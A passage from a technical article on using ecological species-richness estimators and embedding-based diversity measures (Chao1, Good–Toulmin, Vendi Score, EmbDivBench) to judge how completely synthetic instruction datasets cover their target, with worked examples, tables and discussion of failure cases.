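| 2 | 60 | −15.0 | −60 | −240 |
| 3 | 35 | +4.4 | +35 | +280 |
| 4 | 25 | −1.6 | −25 | −400 |
| 5 | 20 | +0.6 | +20 | +640 |
| 10 | 20 | −0.0 | −20 | −20,480 |
| 11 | 15 | +0.0 | +15 | +30,720 |
| 18 | 5 | −0.0 | −5 | −1,310,720 |
| New categories | | 48 | 80 | −1,299,960 |

When t is below one, the powers of t shrink and the forecast depends mostly on singletons and doubletons, which is sensible. At t = 1, every category counts equally, as plus or minus one. Above one, the powers grow and the most common categories dominate the forecast. A category with 18 items is almost irrelevant to how many rare ones remain, but at t = 2 the formula multiplies it by 262,144. If one of those five categories had 19 items instead, the forecast would rise by more than 780,000. The method is unbiased in theory, but its variance makes it useless for forecasting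 beyond about a doubling of the sample.

The usual alternative treats all unseen categories as equally rare. In the example, that means 120 categories with a probability of 0.001 each, so m further draws should find 120 × (1 − 0.999^m) of them. For 1,000 draws this gives 76, close to the 80 from Good–Toulmin, and for longer forecasts it never exceeds 120. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) tested estimators of this type on simulated data and large species inventories. The estimators were accurate over short ranges, but over long ranges their accuracy depended on the distance and on the order q of the Hill number.

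### Whether to pay for another 1,000

The next 1,000 instructions should add roughly 75 to 80 new categories, and about 880 of those instructions should fall in categories the team already has. The first batch yielded one category per 3.3 instructions. The second would yield one new category per 13 or so, and a third batch of 1,000 would add about 28, or one per 36. Sample coverage would rise from 0.88 to about 0.96 after the second batch.

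Generating another 1,000 instructions is therefore reasonable if generation is cheap and the team values rare categories, but running the same prompt until nothing new appears is probably a bad plan. By Chao and Colwell's formulas, reaching 95% of the estimated 420 categories would take about 1,740 more instructions, and reaching zero singletons would take about 7,600. Both figures are optimistic because 420 is a lower bound. For about the same money, the team could try a different prompt or different source documents, though the estimates cover only what this generator would produce under this prompt.

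Buying 200 items first would be a sensible way to test the assumptions. Both forecasts predict about 22 new categories from those items, so a result of 5 or 50 would suggest that something is wrong with the assumptions. Someone should also read the new items, because the calculation counts a report of fraud and a garbled sentence as one new category each.

### Why no sample can fix the total

Chao1 gives only a lower bound on the number of categories, and better statistics can't remove this limitation. Suppose 0.5% of a generator's output comes from extremely rare categories. A sample of 1,000 would contain about five such items, and each would almost certainly be a singleton. A generator with 10,000 of these rare categories and one with a million would therefore produce samples that look the same, so no formula applied to the sample can distinguish them.

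In *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013) constructed three communities that fitted a soil bacteria sample of 26,079 individuals from 2,880 species. The communities had 10,000, 100,000 and a million species, but their expected accumulation curves coincided up to the sample's size, so the curve could not distinguish between them. Rare species made up 0.5% of each community.

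Ranking by Chao1 is unreliable too. In another of their constructed examples, one community had a twentieth as many species as another, but Chao1 estimated that it had almost ten times more. The community with fewer species had many moderately rare ones, which show up in a sample, while the richer community had a huge number of very rare ones. A developer who ranks two generators by Chao1 could make the same mistake.

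An upper limit on the number of species requires outside information. Haegeman and colleagues calculate one by assuming that each unseen species has a single individual, but they need an estimate of the size of the whole community. A language model's output has no obvious equivalent to community size, since the model can generate text indefinitely. Li and Li note that many accumulation curves have no ceiling, and that misidentification keeps creating apparent new species. A topic classifier that sometimes invents a label would similarly keep adding apparent new topics to a synthetic dataset.

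Hill numbers of higher order are much easier to estimate, because rare categories hardly affect them. Haegeman and colleagues calculated lower and upper estimates for a simulated community of a million species. For orders above 1, the two were almost equal, even with a sample of 100. At order 1, the gap between them narrowed as the sample grew, and below order 1 they were far apart. Nine real samples from soil and seawater showed the same pattern.

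Order 2 is the easiest to estimate because it depends only on how often two random items share a category, and even a modest sample contains many pairs. The worked example has 499,500 pairs, of which 3,005 share a category, so D₂ is about 166. Splitting the rarest 0.5% of the output into a million categories would barely change it.

Haegeman and colleagues recommend reporting orders 1 and 2 instead of the number of species. That seems right for describing how concentrated a generator's output is, but it solves only part of the problem for target coverage. The measures that can be estimated well from a sample largely ignore rare categories, so a team that cares about rare requests needs another way to look for them.

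### Comparing generators at equal sample coverage

A sample can't determine the total, but it can support a fairer comparison between generators. The traditional method is to rarefy the larger sample to the size of the smaller one. This removes the advantage of having drawn more items, but it still understates differences between generators, because the same number of draws covers a larger share of a narrow generator's range than of a broad one's.

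Suppose one generator has 50 equally likely categories and another has 500. After 100 draws, the expected numbers of distinct categories seen are 43 and 91, so the second generator appears about twice as varied when it is ten times as varied. Sample coverage is 87% for the narrow generator and 18% for the broad one. The broad one would need about 1,009 draws to reach 87%, and would by then have produced about 434 categories, ten times as many as the narrow one had after 100 draws.

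*Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) proposes comparing samples at equal coverage for this reason. It reanalyses data on beetles from two forest sites in Costa Rica. The second-growth forest had 140 species among 976 beetles and the old-growth forest had 112 among 237, so the second-growth site looks richer by raw species count.

| Comparison | Old-growth species | Second-growth species | Ratio |
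|---|---|---|---|
| All beetles caught | 112 | 140 | 0.80 |
| Equal size (237 beetles each) | 112 | 70.2 | 1.60 |
| Equal sample coverage (0.65) | 112 | 31.3 | 3.58 |

Only 56 beetles from the second-growth forest were needed to reach a coverage of 0.65. The choice of method matters less when both samples are nearly complete. In the other example, which compares birds in a woodland and a heath, the ratio was 1.55 at equal size and 1.73 at a coverage of 0.995.

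To compare the worked example with a generator whose sample coverage is 0.95, the team would rarefy the second sample until its estimated coverage fell to 0.88, then compare its number of categories with the worked example's 300. This comparison includes only the more common part of each generator's output, so it avoids most of the trouble with very rare categories. The team has to report the coverage level with the result because the ratio can change with it. For the beetles, the ratio was 2.56 at a coverage of 0.55 and 4.73 at 0.83, where the old-growth figure is an extrapolation.

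### Uses close to synthetic data

In the earliest of three related studies, *Getting It All from the Crowd*, Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012) used people instead of a language model. They studied a database that uses paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to fill in missing records. If a user asks for every ice cream flavour, the database needs a way to detect when the list is nearly complete. The researchers tested species estimators on this problem with more than 25,000 tasks.

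One query asked workers to name the 50 US states. The accumulation curve rose quickly, then more slowly until all 50 had appeared. Workers named some states, such as California and New York, far more often than others. An estimator that assumes all items are equally common gives too low a total when some are more common than others. In the worked example, that assumption would give about 313 categories, while Chao1 gives 420. Chao's 1992 estimator, which uses sample coverage and adjusts for unevenness, would give 484. The estimated number of unseen categories therefore ranges from 13 to 184, depending on the formula.

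The classical methods also needed adjusting for human behaviour. Some workers supplied a disproportionate number of answers, and some gave the same answers in the same order, probably from a shared list. Trushkowsky and colleagues developed corrections for both. They also gave users a way to weigh the cost of more answers against the gain in completeness, which is essentially the decision about the next 1,000 instructions.

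Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied species estimation to language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They queried each of nine models 30,000 times, asking for 20 mathematical theorems each time, and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases. Two names counted as the same theorem if they led to the same page. To estimate how many more theorems each model could name, they used a smoothed version of the Good–Toulmin forecast, which shrinks the unstable later terms and keeps only the first six, eight or ten.

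GPT-3.5 named more distinct theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge. This range seems too low for theorems, because seven of the nine models had named more than half of their estimated total.

Li and colleagues tested their forecasts by hiding part of the data and predicting it from the rest. The forecasts did well, but the tests went only up to three times the size of the observed part. The published totals assume 100 times as many further queries. They chose 100 because the estimates levelled off at around 80 times. This is weak support, because the smoothed formula levels off on any data when the number of terms is fixed. The evidence is therefore good for short forecasts but poor for the totals, which the reversal between the two GPT models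 depends on.

Li and colleagues' third application is the closest to synthetic data. Each model answered an open-ended prompt 1,000 times, for example by naming a possible use of language models, and the researchers grouped answers with nearby embeddings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 696 distinct uses and DeepSeek-V3 gave 17. These counts show a large difference in repetition between models given the same prompt. The estimated totals, 3,013 and 48, are much less certain because they extrapolate from 1,000 answers to another 100,000.

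Several of the same researchers later used the estimator to choose in-context examples, the worked examples a user puts in a prompt to show a model what to do. Their method, *UCS* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026), clusters a pool of examples by the model's own embeddings. It then adds a bonus to the score that an existing selection method gives a candidate set. The bonus is based on the number of clusters the set contains plus the estimated number still unseen.

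The experiments tested three selection methods on three models and three datasets of user requests labelled by intent, with ten examples per prompt. The largest gain was 6.2 percentage points, from 60.9% to 67.1%, with a method that picks one set of examples for all questions. Methods that pick examples for each question mostly gained less than two points, often within the variation between runs. On three reasoning tasks the largest gain was 12.5 points, but each test had only 40 questions, so that is five more correct answers.

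The unseen estimate appeared to help in one comparison. On one dataset, accuracy was 54.3% with a bonus for observed clusters alone and 57.1% with the full bonus, but on another there was no difference. It is less clear that the gains came from better coverage. On a banking dataset with 77 intents, a single cluster held 8,970 of the 10,003 examples, so the clusters poorly reflected what customers ask. The estimator also assumes a random sample, while the method deliberately selects its examples. The bonus may therefore be useful for selecting examples even if it isn't a valid estimate of what is missing.

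None of these three studies estimated the missing categories in an instruction or preference dataset. The work on open-ended prompts comes closest, because it uses repeated, separate outputs from a fixed prompt. A developer with a log of raw generations could test the method by using the first half to forecast how many new categories appear in the second, then counting them. This would take no extra generation, and because the second half only doubles the sample, the forecast would stay within the range where the Good–Toulmin formula is stable.

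## When do ecological estimates fail on generated text?

The worked example assumed that the 1,000 instructions fell into clear categories, had not been filtered, and were independent draws from the generator. Real synthetic datasets often break all three assumptions, sometimes badly enough to make the estimates meaningless.

### Text has no natural species

Ecologists can usually agree on whether two beetles belong to the same species, but someone has to choose a rule for deciding whether two instructions are of the same kind. For large datasets, the rule is usually a similarity threshold, above which a program puts two texts in the same category. The choice of threshold can determine whether the accumulation curve flattens.

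The experiments in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* show this for short pieces of prompt text, such as "no filler words", that improve a model's performance on a task. The researchers did three separate runs for each of five benchmarks and collected 60 pieces per run. They grouped the pieces by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together.

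With a threshold of 0.5, nearly every piece was its own category, and the estimated chance that the next one would be new stayed near 1. With a threshold of 0.25, the same data gave a Chao1 estimate of about 191 categories for HoVer, a fact-checking task, and about 550 for IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. The researchers conclude that whether the number of categories levels off depends on how finely the data is divided, not on the task.

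Word overlap is a poor measure of meaning here, as it is in the Self-Instruct filter. "Be concise" and "Keep the answer short" share no words, so they stay separate at both thresholds, which can add a false singleton. "Use a formal tone" and "Use an informal tone" are opposite requests, but their similarity is 0.33, so the 0.25 threshold merges them. Embedding similarity should catch more paraphrases, but it still requires choosing a threshold and an embedding model.

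Microbial ecologists have a similar problem, because many of the bacteria in a sample have no species name. They often sequence a single gene, 16S rRNA, and group nearly identical sequences, traditionally those that are at least 97% identical. In *Alignment and clustering of phylogenetic markers*, White, Navlakha and colleagues (2010) tested this approach on 1,677 sequences from 49 known species. They tried hundreds of combinations of software and threshold, including settings from published studies.

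| Grouping | Maximum distance within a cluster | Clusters | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known species | – | 49 | 67 |
| Closest match to the known species | 5% | 56 | 116 |
| Best match with another alignment program | 6% | 56 | 176 |
| Settings from a soil study | 3% | 99 | 169 |
| Settings from a termite gut study | 1% | 185 | 351 |

The two groupings with 56 clusters are perhaps the most worrying. Both have nearly the right number of clusters, but their Chao1 estimates differ by 60 and are far above the estimate of 67 from the known species. A few sequences that end up alone in a cluster can make this much difference. Even the best method could not group seven of the 49 species correctly at any threshold.

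In *Setting new boundaries of 16S rRNA gene identity for prokaryotic taxonomy*, Hackmann (2025) compared sequences from 19,556 strains and recorded the lowest identity within each species, genus and family. In 90% of cases, this was between 97.2% and 100% for a species, 90.1% and 99.0% for a genus, and 80.1% and 94.1% for a family. The ranges overlap, so a strain that is 94% identical to its nearest relative could belong to a new genus or a new family. Using exact sequences doesn't solve the problem. According to *16S rRNA phylogeny and clustering is not a reliable proxy*, the genus *Streptomyces* has 14,239 known distinct sequences but only about 650 recognised species.

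Categories of text probably overlap at least as much, since changing one word can change the whole task. *Rapid Succession of Actively Transcribing Denitrifier Populations in Agricultural Soil* offers a practical remedy. The researchers gradually raised the identity threshold from 0.6 to 1 and counted the clusters and the known genera among them. Above a certain point, the number of clusters increased but no new genera appeared, so they set the threshold there.

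A developer could do the same with a few hundred instructions that people have labelled by type of request. Reporting the estimate at one finer and one coarser threshold would also help. If the choice between two generators changes with the threshold, the estimate isn't a good reason to prefer either.

### Deduplication destroys the counts

Suppose the team in the worked example removes duplicates before counting and keeps one instruction from each of the 300 categories. Every category is now a singleton, so f₁ and n are both 300, and estimated sample coverage is 1 − 300/300 = 0. The bias-corrected Chao1 formula, which works without doubletons, gives

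300 + (300 × 299)/2 = 45,150

From the raw output, the same formulas gave a sample coverage of 0.88 and a total of about 417 categories. The generator hasn't changed, but the team has thrown away the repeats that showed how close the generator was to running out of new categories. Real filters mostly remove near-copies and may leave several items per category, so they usually distort the estimates less, but in the same direction.

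Removing rare items causes the opposite error. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, warn about this in microbiology, where many laboratories now treat every distinct gene sequence as its own unit (an amplicon sequence variant). Software can't reliably distinguish a real sequence that occurs once, called a singleton, from a sequencing error, so common programs delete singletons by default. Researchers then run Chao1 on the remaining counts, even though it needs the number of singletons.

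In the worked example, deleting the 120 singletons would leave 880 instructions in 180 categories. Estimated sample coverage would be 100% and Chao1 would be 180. Depending on the filter, the same 1,000 instructions can give an estimated total of 180, 417 or 45,150 categories.

Deng and colleagues don't think keeping the singletons solves the problem, because a large share of them are errors. Taking a random subsample afterwards doesn't help either, because the new singletons it creates come from the subsampling and give no information about the rare organisms that the software deleted. To estimate richness, they suggest going back to clusters at 97% identity, where errors matter less. For sequence variants, they recommend measures that depend less on singletons, such as the Shannon and Simpson indices.

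Text pipelines can delete rare items too, for example when a clustering program drops small clusters as noise. Žatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, counted the companies that language models name when asked for buying advice. The original extraction program ignored most single-word names that occurred only once in the pooled answers to a question. Restoring eligible names raised the median number of companies per question for one model, Mistral Large, from 31 to 38. It also made the list look less complete, because ten answers would now reveal 89.7% of the companies found in 15 answers, down from 94.3%.

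To keep ecological estimates valid, developers can assign categories and save the counts before deduplication. Filters that judge each item by itself, such as a check for garbled text, do much less harm. If the raw outputs are independent draws, those that pass such a check are independent draws from the generator's acceptable output. A deduplication filter, such as the one in Self-Instruct, instead rejects an item because of the others in the pool. If a developer has released only the filtered data, outsiders can still calculate its Hill numbers, but these describe the dataset, not the generator. To estimate what the generator would produce next, someone would have to run it again and keep every output.

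### Outputs that depend on one another

Good–Turing assumes independent draws, but in a loop like Self-Instruct, early outputs influence later ones. Other pipelines request many items in one call, and a model tends to avoid repeating itself within a list. Li and colleagues split such lists into separate items before counting, but the items still aren't independent.

The resulting estimate can be too high or too low. For example, if a model writes the same 20 distinct instructions on every call, all 20 are singletons after the first call, so the estimated missing mass is 100% even though the next call will add nothing.

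Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, analyse the opposite case, a generator that usually repeats its last category and occasionally makes a fresh draw. Suppose it makes a fresh draw 10% of the time, from 10,000 equally common categories. Then 1,000 outputs will contain about 100 categories, so the true missing mass is about 99%. But most of those categories appear in streaks and only about ten appear just once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is about 1%. Pananjady and colleagues prove that a longer sequence doesn't remove the error if the number of categories is large relative to the sequence's length.

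One solution is to leave out a window of neighbouring outputs along with the item that Good–Turing sets aside, and to count the item as new if its category doesn't appear in the remaining outputs. This works when the dependence between outputs fades within the window. It probably wouldn't be enough for Self-Instruct, where an early instruction can be reused as an example thousands of steps later.

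The more general solution is to count runs instead of items. A run can be one call, or one complete loop with its own pool, as long as the runs don't influence each other. The Chao2 estimator replaces singletons and doubletons with Q₁, the number of categories found in exactly one run, and Q₂, the number found in exactly two. With m runs,

total categories ≥ observed + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

With Chao2, a category counts once per call, however often it appears there. Suppose the 1,000 instructions came from 50 calls of 20 each, and that 30 categories besides the 120 singletons appeared in only one call. Q₁, the number of categories found in exactly one call, is then 150. If Q₂, the number found in exactly two, is 50, Chao2 gives about 220 unseen categories and a total of about 520, compared with 420 from Chao1. Dividing Q₁ by the number of calls gives an expected three new categories from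 another call, compared with 2.4 from the item-based estimate.

*Inventory statistics meet big data* notes that researchers can always convert counts of individuals within sampling units into presence or absence, but generally can't do the reverse. A developer should therefore store a run identifier with every raw output. When drawing the accumulation curve, the developer should shuffle whole runs, because shuffling individual items breaks up clumps and tends to make the curve rise too fast. *Using museum specimens to estimate broad-scale species richness* describes the same effect for species that cluster in space.

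Žatuchin's audit shows how to treat the run as the unit. It asked six model configurations 50 buying questions, such as which customer database is best for a small business. Each configuration answered each question 15 times, each time in a fresh conversation, for a total of 4,500 answers. A company counted at most once per answer. If a company appears in f of the 15 answers, the chance that k randomly chosen answers all omit it is C(15 − f, k)/C(15, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Ten randomly chosen answers have a two-in-three chance of including a company that appears in only one of the 15.

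With the original extraction, ten answers recovered a median of 92.6% to 95.2% of the companies found across all 15 answers, depending on the configuration. Žatuchin warns that this is a share of a finite collection, not of everything the model might name. The warning has some weight because Žatuchin heads a company that sells such audits.

Chao2 could make an incomplete list look complete. For Sonar, the one configuration that searched the web, the median ratio of observed companies to the Chao2 estimate was 1.00, which suggests that the lists were complete. But for 32 of the 50 questions, at least one company appeared in only one answer. For 12 questions, exactly one company appeared in only one answer (Q₁ = 1) and none appeared in exactly two (Q₂ = 0). The formula used when Q₂ = 0 adds Q₁(Q₁ − 1)/2 to the observed count, so for these questions it added zero.

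The runs also need to be comparable. *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity* treats each of 492 studies as one unit, but notes that the studies may not represent similar effort. In text generation, comparable runs would not mix calls that request five items with calls that request 50.

Having too few runs is probably the more common problem. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, the pooled Chao1 estimate for HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, was 337. Leaving out one of the three runs at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498. Randomly reordering the pooled items smoothed the curve but couldn't reveal this uncertainty.

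### Scores that grow with the sample

Richness rises as a sample grows, and so do diversity scores that look like fixed properties of a generator. Shannon entropy, for example, is too low on average in a finite sample. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) gives the classical approximation for the shortfall, (r − 1)/(2n), where r is the true number of categories and n is the sample size. With 300 categories and 1,000 items, the shortfall is 0.15, which makes the Hill number of order 1 about 14% too low. With 10,000 items, the Hill number is about 1.5% too low.

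Farnia and colleagues also prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi Score never falls as the number of independent samples rises. So a dataset of 20,000 items will tend to score higher than one of 5,000, even if the same generator wrote both.

How quickly the Vendi Score settles depends on the similarity function. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, compared two common choices on images, videos and paragraphs that GPT-4 had written about 100 countries. With cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings, the score converged rapidly. In their theory, the number of samples needed is on the order of the number of values in each embedding. On photographs with embeddings of 768 values, the score had almost settled by 5,000 samples.

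With a Gaussian similarity function, which falls off exponentially with the squared distance between embeddings, the Vendi Score was still growing considerably at 20,000 samples, even for the GPT-4 paragraphs, which had a narrow subject. Calculating the score exactly is impractical for much larger samples, so researchers could not keep adding samples until it levelled off. A Gaussian Vendi Score of 500, for example, is hard to interpret without the sample size.

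Ospanov and Farnia propose a truncated score that keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and spreads the remaining weight equally among them. With t = 10,000, the score stabilized shortly after 10,000 samples. The truncated score measures a different quantity from the full score, and its value can depend on t, so comparisons need to use the same t.

The Vendi Score of order 2 is simpler and equals one divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs, including each item paired with itself. Ospanov and Farnia prove that it converges for any similarity function, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items sampled. The self-pairs bias the score downward. If the true score is D, the average squared similarity in the sample is expected to be 1/D + (1 − 1/D)/n. For a true score of 100, a sample of 100 items gives about 50, a sample of 1,000 gives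 about 91, and a sample of 10,000 gives about 99. Order 2 has the usual drawback that rare kinds of item hardly affect the score.

If a team prefers order 1, the simplest precaution is to compare datasets at the same sample size. Farnia and colleagues did this by averaging scores over random subsets of each size, and found that generated images scored below real ones at every size they tried. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) calculates word entropy from equal numbers of tokens when comparing samples of AI agents' posts. Plotting the score against sample size also helps, because two curves that are still rising may cross at larger sizes.

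The ordinary bootstrap can give misleading error bars for diversity scores. It draws a new sample of the same size with replacement, so only about 63% of the original items appear, and the rest of the sample is duplicates. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), which measured the diversity of 73 websites, rejects this method because the duplicates bias the score downwards. The sites had an order-2 Vendi Score of 12.0. Drawing 66 of them without replacement gave a range of 11.0 to 12.8, while a jackknife, which leaves out one site at a time, gave a 95% interval of 9.1 to 15.0. The two ranges measure different things, and the narrower one doesn't capture the full uncertainty about a generator.

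### A flat curve with most of the target missing

Suppose a team has avoided all these problems. Its target space contains 1,000 kinds of request, but its generator can produce only 300 of them, all equally often. The table shows what the team should expect as it draws more instructions.

| Instructions drawn | Kinds found | Sample coverage | Target coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 190 | 63% | 19% |
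| 1,000 | 289 | 96% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 100% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 100% | 30% |

By 3,000 draws the curve is flat, there are almost certainly no singletons, and Chao1 estimates 300 kinds. These results correctly show that the generator has run out of new kinds, but 700 of the 1,000 kinds the team needs are still missing. If the target contained 10,000 kinds, the sample would look the same, but target coverage would be 3% instead of 30%.

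Changing the generator can show how much of a limit comes from the model. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, the estimate of 337 categories for HotpotQA came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A stronger model gave 1,061 for the same benchmark. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the smaller estimate clearly shouldn't be treated as the size of the space. In Žatuchin's audit, the six configurations together named a median of 38.5 companies per question, and the best single configuration named 83.1% of the combined list.

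Running a second generator is a useful test because any new kinds it produces are direct evidence of gaps in the first, but agreement between the two is much weaker evidence of completeness. Suppose the second generator also produces 300 kinds, 250 of which the first produced too. The standard capture–recapture estimate multiplies the two totals and divides by the overlap, which gives 300 × 300/250 = 360 kinds. This assumes that the generators find kinds independently, but models trained on similar data are likely to miss many of the same things. Finding the other 640 kinds would require comparing the data with a source outside both generators, such as a list of required kinds or a log of real requests.

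## Which embedding-based measures detect a real change in diversity?

Embeddings let a team measure diversity without defining categories, but it still needs a formula that turns the embeddings into one score. A common choice in language processing is mean pairwise distance, the average distance between all pairs of items. Some papers plot several datasets on a two-dimensional map and treat the one that covers the largest area as the most diverse.

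Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, mapped SynthQuestions, a set of one million instructions that language models wrote from web documents. They sampled 10,000 instructions from each dataset, computed embeddings and plotted them with t-SNE. SynthQuestions occupied "the most extensive area" among the five datasets shown, and they took this to imply that it covers more diverse topics.

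### Why the area of a t-SNE plot is not a measurement

t-SNE tries to place items that are neighbours in the original space near each other on the map. It starts by calculating how strongly each item i counts every other item j as a neighbour:

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two embeddings. The program sets a separate width σᵢ for each item so that every item has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. Items in crowded regions get smaller widths than items in sparse regions, which removes most of the information about how spread out each region is.

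*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows that two clusters can look about the same size on a t-SNE map even when one is ten times as dispersed as the other. A dataset of near-paraphrases could therefore fill as much of a shared map as a far more varied one.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the map stays the same if all distances grow by the same factor, or if all squared distances grow by the same amount. This is because doubling every distance also doubles the widths in the formula, and adding a constant to the squared distances multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. The paper also proves that t-SNE can't show one item as extremely far from all the others. In its experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster, so an unusual request may look ordinary on the map.

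A t-SNE plot can still suggest groups of instructions worth reading. Zhu, Xu and colleagues also report that, of the synthetic datasets they compared, SynthQuestions had the highest Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of distinct items. This is better evidence of diversity than the plot, especially because the samples were the same size.

### Four families of measures

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* sorts 21 measures into four families by the main step in their calculation. A measure's name is an unreliable guide to what it calculates. For example, different papers have used "Remote-Clique" for the sum of all pairwise distances and for their mean.

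Distance-based measures combine the distances directly. For n items, mean pairwise distance is

(2/(n(n − 1))) Σ dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs

Like the Gini–Simpson index, it changes very little once a dataset is fairly varied, so noise in real text can easily hide a large difference in diversity.

Geometry-based measures describe the shape or spread of the cloud of embeddings. Cluster Inertia sorts the items into clusters and adds up the squared distances from each embedding eᵢ to the centre μ of its cluster:

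Σ |eᵢ − μ|²

The user has to choose the number of clusters, and the clustering program can give different results from different random starting points.

Distribution-based measures include the Vendi Score and DCScore, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, designed for generated data. DCScore treats each item as its own class and asks how confidently a simple classifier could tell it from the rest. If Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of items i and j, the score is

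Σᵢ [exp(Kᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Kᵢⱼ/τ)]

DCScore in principle runs from 1 for identical items to n for n completely distinct ones. The scaling setting τ largely determines the value, so a reported score is hard to interpret without it. With cosine similarity, 10,000 completely unrelated instructions score about 2.7 if τ is 1 and about 6,900 if τ is 0.1.

Graph-based measures treat items as points joined by links. Graph Entropy takes the distances from one item to all the others, divides them by their total to get shares fᵢⱼ, and calculates the Shannon entropy of those shares. It then adds up the results for all items:

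−Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ ln fᵢⱼ

The score uses each distance's share of the total, so halving every distance leaves it unchanged. A thousand paraphrases of one request, all equally far apart, would get the maximum score. The score also grows with the number of items, so comparisons need datasets of equal size.

### EmbDivBench

The same paper tests all 21 measures on a benchmark called EmbDivBench. Each test is a sequence of five datasets, with 10,000 items in each, in which only one component of diversity changes:

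| Component | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 categories | Equal category sizes, 10 broader groups |
| Balance | From equal sizes to half the items in one category | 50 categories, 10 broader groups |
| Disparity | The 50 categories come from 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 broader groups | 50 categories of equal size |

In the simulated tier, the items are random points that form clusters within larger clusters, so the correct order is certain and no embedding model is involved. In the text tier, the items are sentences from English Wikipedia, the categories are topics such as anthropology, and the broader groups are domains such as the humanities. The researchers chose domains and topics whose names were far apart in embedding space. The measures receive only the embeddings, not the labels.

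A measure's result is the rank correlation between its scores and the true order, averaged over five random versions of each sequence. A correlation of 1 means all five datasets are in the right order, and swapping two neighbouring datasets lowers it to 0.9.

On simulated data, six measures had average correlations of at least 0.9 on every component of diversity, with little variation between versions, but none did on Wikipedia text. The average correlation for mean pairwise distance fell by about half. Log-Determinant's correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.24 on disparity, the hardest component in both kinds of data. Average correlations fell by only 0.10 for graph-based measures, compared with 0.35 for distribution-based ones.

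Every family had at least one fairly good measure on real text:

| Family | Best measure on Wikipedia text | Average rank correlation | Computing cost (mean pairwise distance = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Graph Entropy | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| Geometry | Cluster Inertia | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| Distance | Chamfer Distance | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Distribution | Vendi Score | 0.77 | 0.03 |

Graph Entropy has a real advantage over the Vendi Score in this test, but not a large one: the gap is roughly equal to the effect of one extra swap per sequence. The Vendi Score also takes much less compute.

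Convex Hull Volume performed worst overall. The benchmark's version uses UMAP, which is similar to t-SNE, to project the embeddings onto two dimensions, then measures the area of the smallest convex shape around the points. This roughly quantifies the claim that a dataset occupies the largest area.

No measure isolated a single component. To count as specific, a measure had to reach 0.9 on one component and stay between −0.2 and 0.2 on the other two. Every measure that responded strongly to one component also responded to another, so a team can't tell from a higher score whether its data has more topics, more evenly sized topics or topics that are further apart.

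The researchers advise against mean pairwise distance. They recommend Graph Entropy for balance and as a general default, followed by the Vendi Score. For variety, they suggest Chamfer Distance (the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour) or MST Dispersion (the total length of the shortest network of links that joins all the items). They also choose MST Dispersion for disparity, but describe it as the best available option, not a reliable one. If every item has an exact copy, Chamfer Distance falls to zero, while MST Dispersion doesn't change because each copy adds a link of zero length.

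### Limits of the benchmark

The Wikipedia labels are fairly noisy. One of the researchers read 750 sentences and found that 134 (17.9%) were not about their assigned topic. For example, one sentence under "Prisons" described where an engineer had studied. It came from an article about the inventor of a metal detector that prisons use.

The researchers don't expect this noise to change the order of the datasets, because its rate showed no clear trend along any sequence. That seems reasonable, though they checked only 50 sentences per level, and the estimated rate ranged from 8% to 28%. The noise may also explain some of the drop between simulated data and real text.

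They list several other limits:

- The benchmark needs distinct categories, but some qualities of text, such as formality, are a matter of degree.
- Wikipedia's domains don't always match differences in meaning. "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" are in different domains but are closely related.
- It tests only whether a measure puts datasets in the right order, not whether the size of a difference means anything.
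- Most measures with adjustable settings ran with only one value for each.
- All the text consists of single sentences from English Wikipedia.

The last limit matters for instruction data because a request has a task as well as a subject. A measure that separates anthropology from materials science may not separate summarising from translating.

Some of the same researchers have released a Python package with 22 measures, described in *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026). The paper includes a simpler test on 1,000 lines of text. They started with news and added scientific abstracts and text from GitHub and YouTube, keeping the number of lines fixed.

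| Sources | Vendi Score | Graph Entropy | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90.1 | 6,898.4 | 0.812 |
| News and abstracts | 137.6 | 6,897.5 | 0.917 |
| News, abstracts and GitHub | 178.8 | 6,900.9 | 0.941 |
| All four | 202.7 | 6,902.2 | 0.952 |

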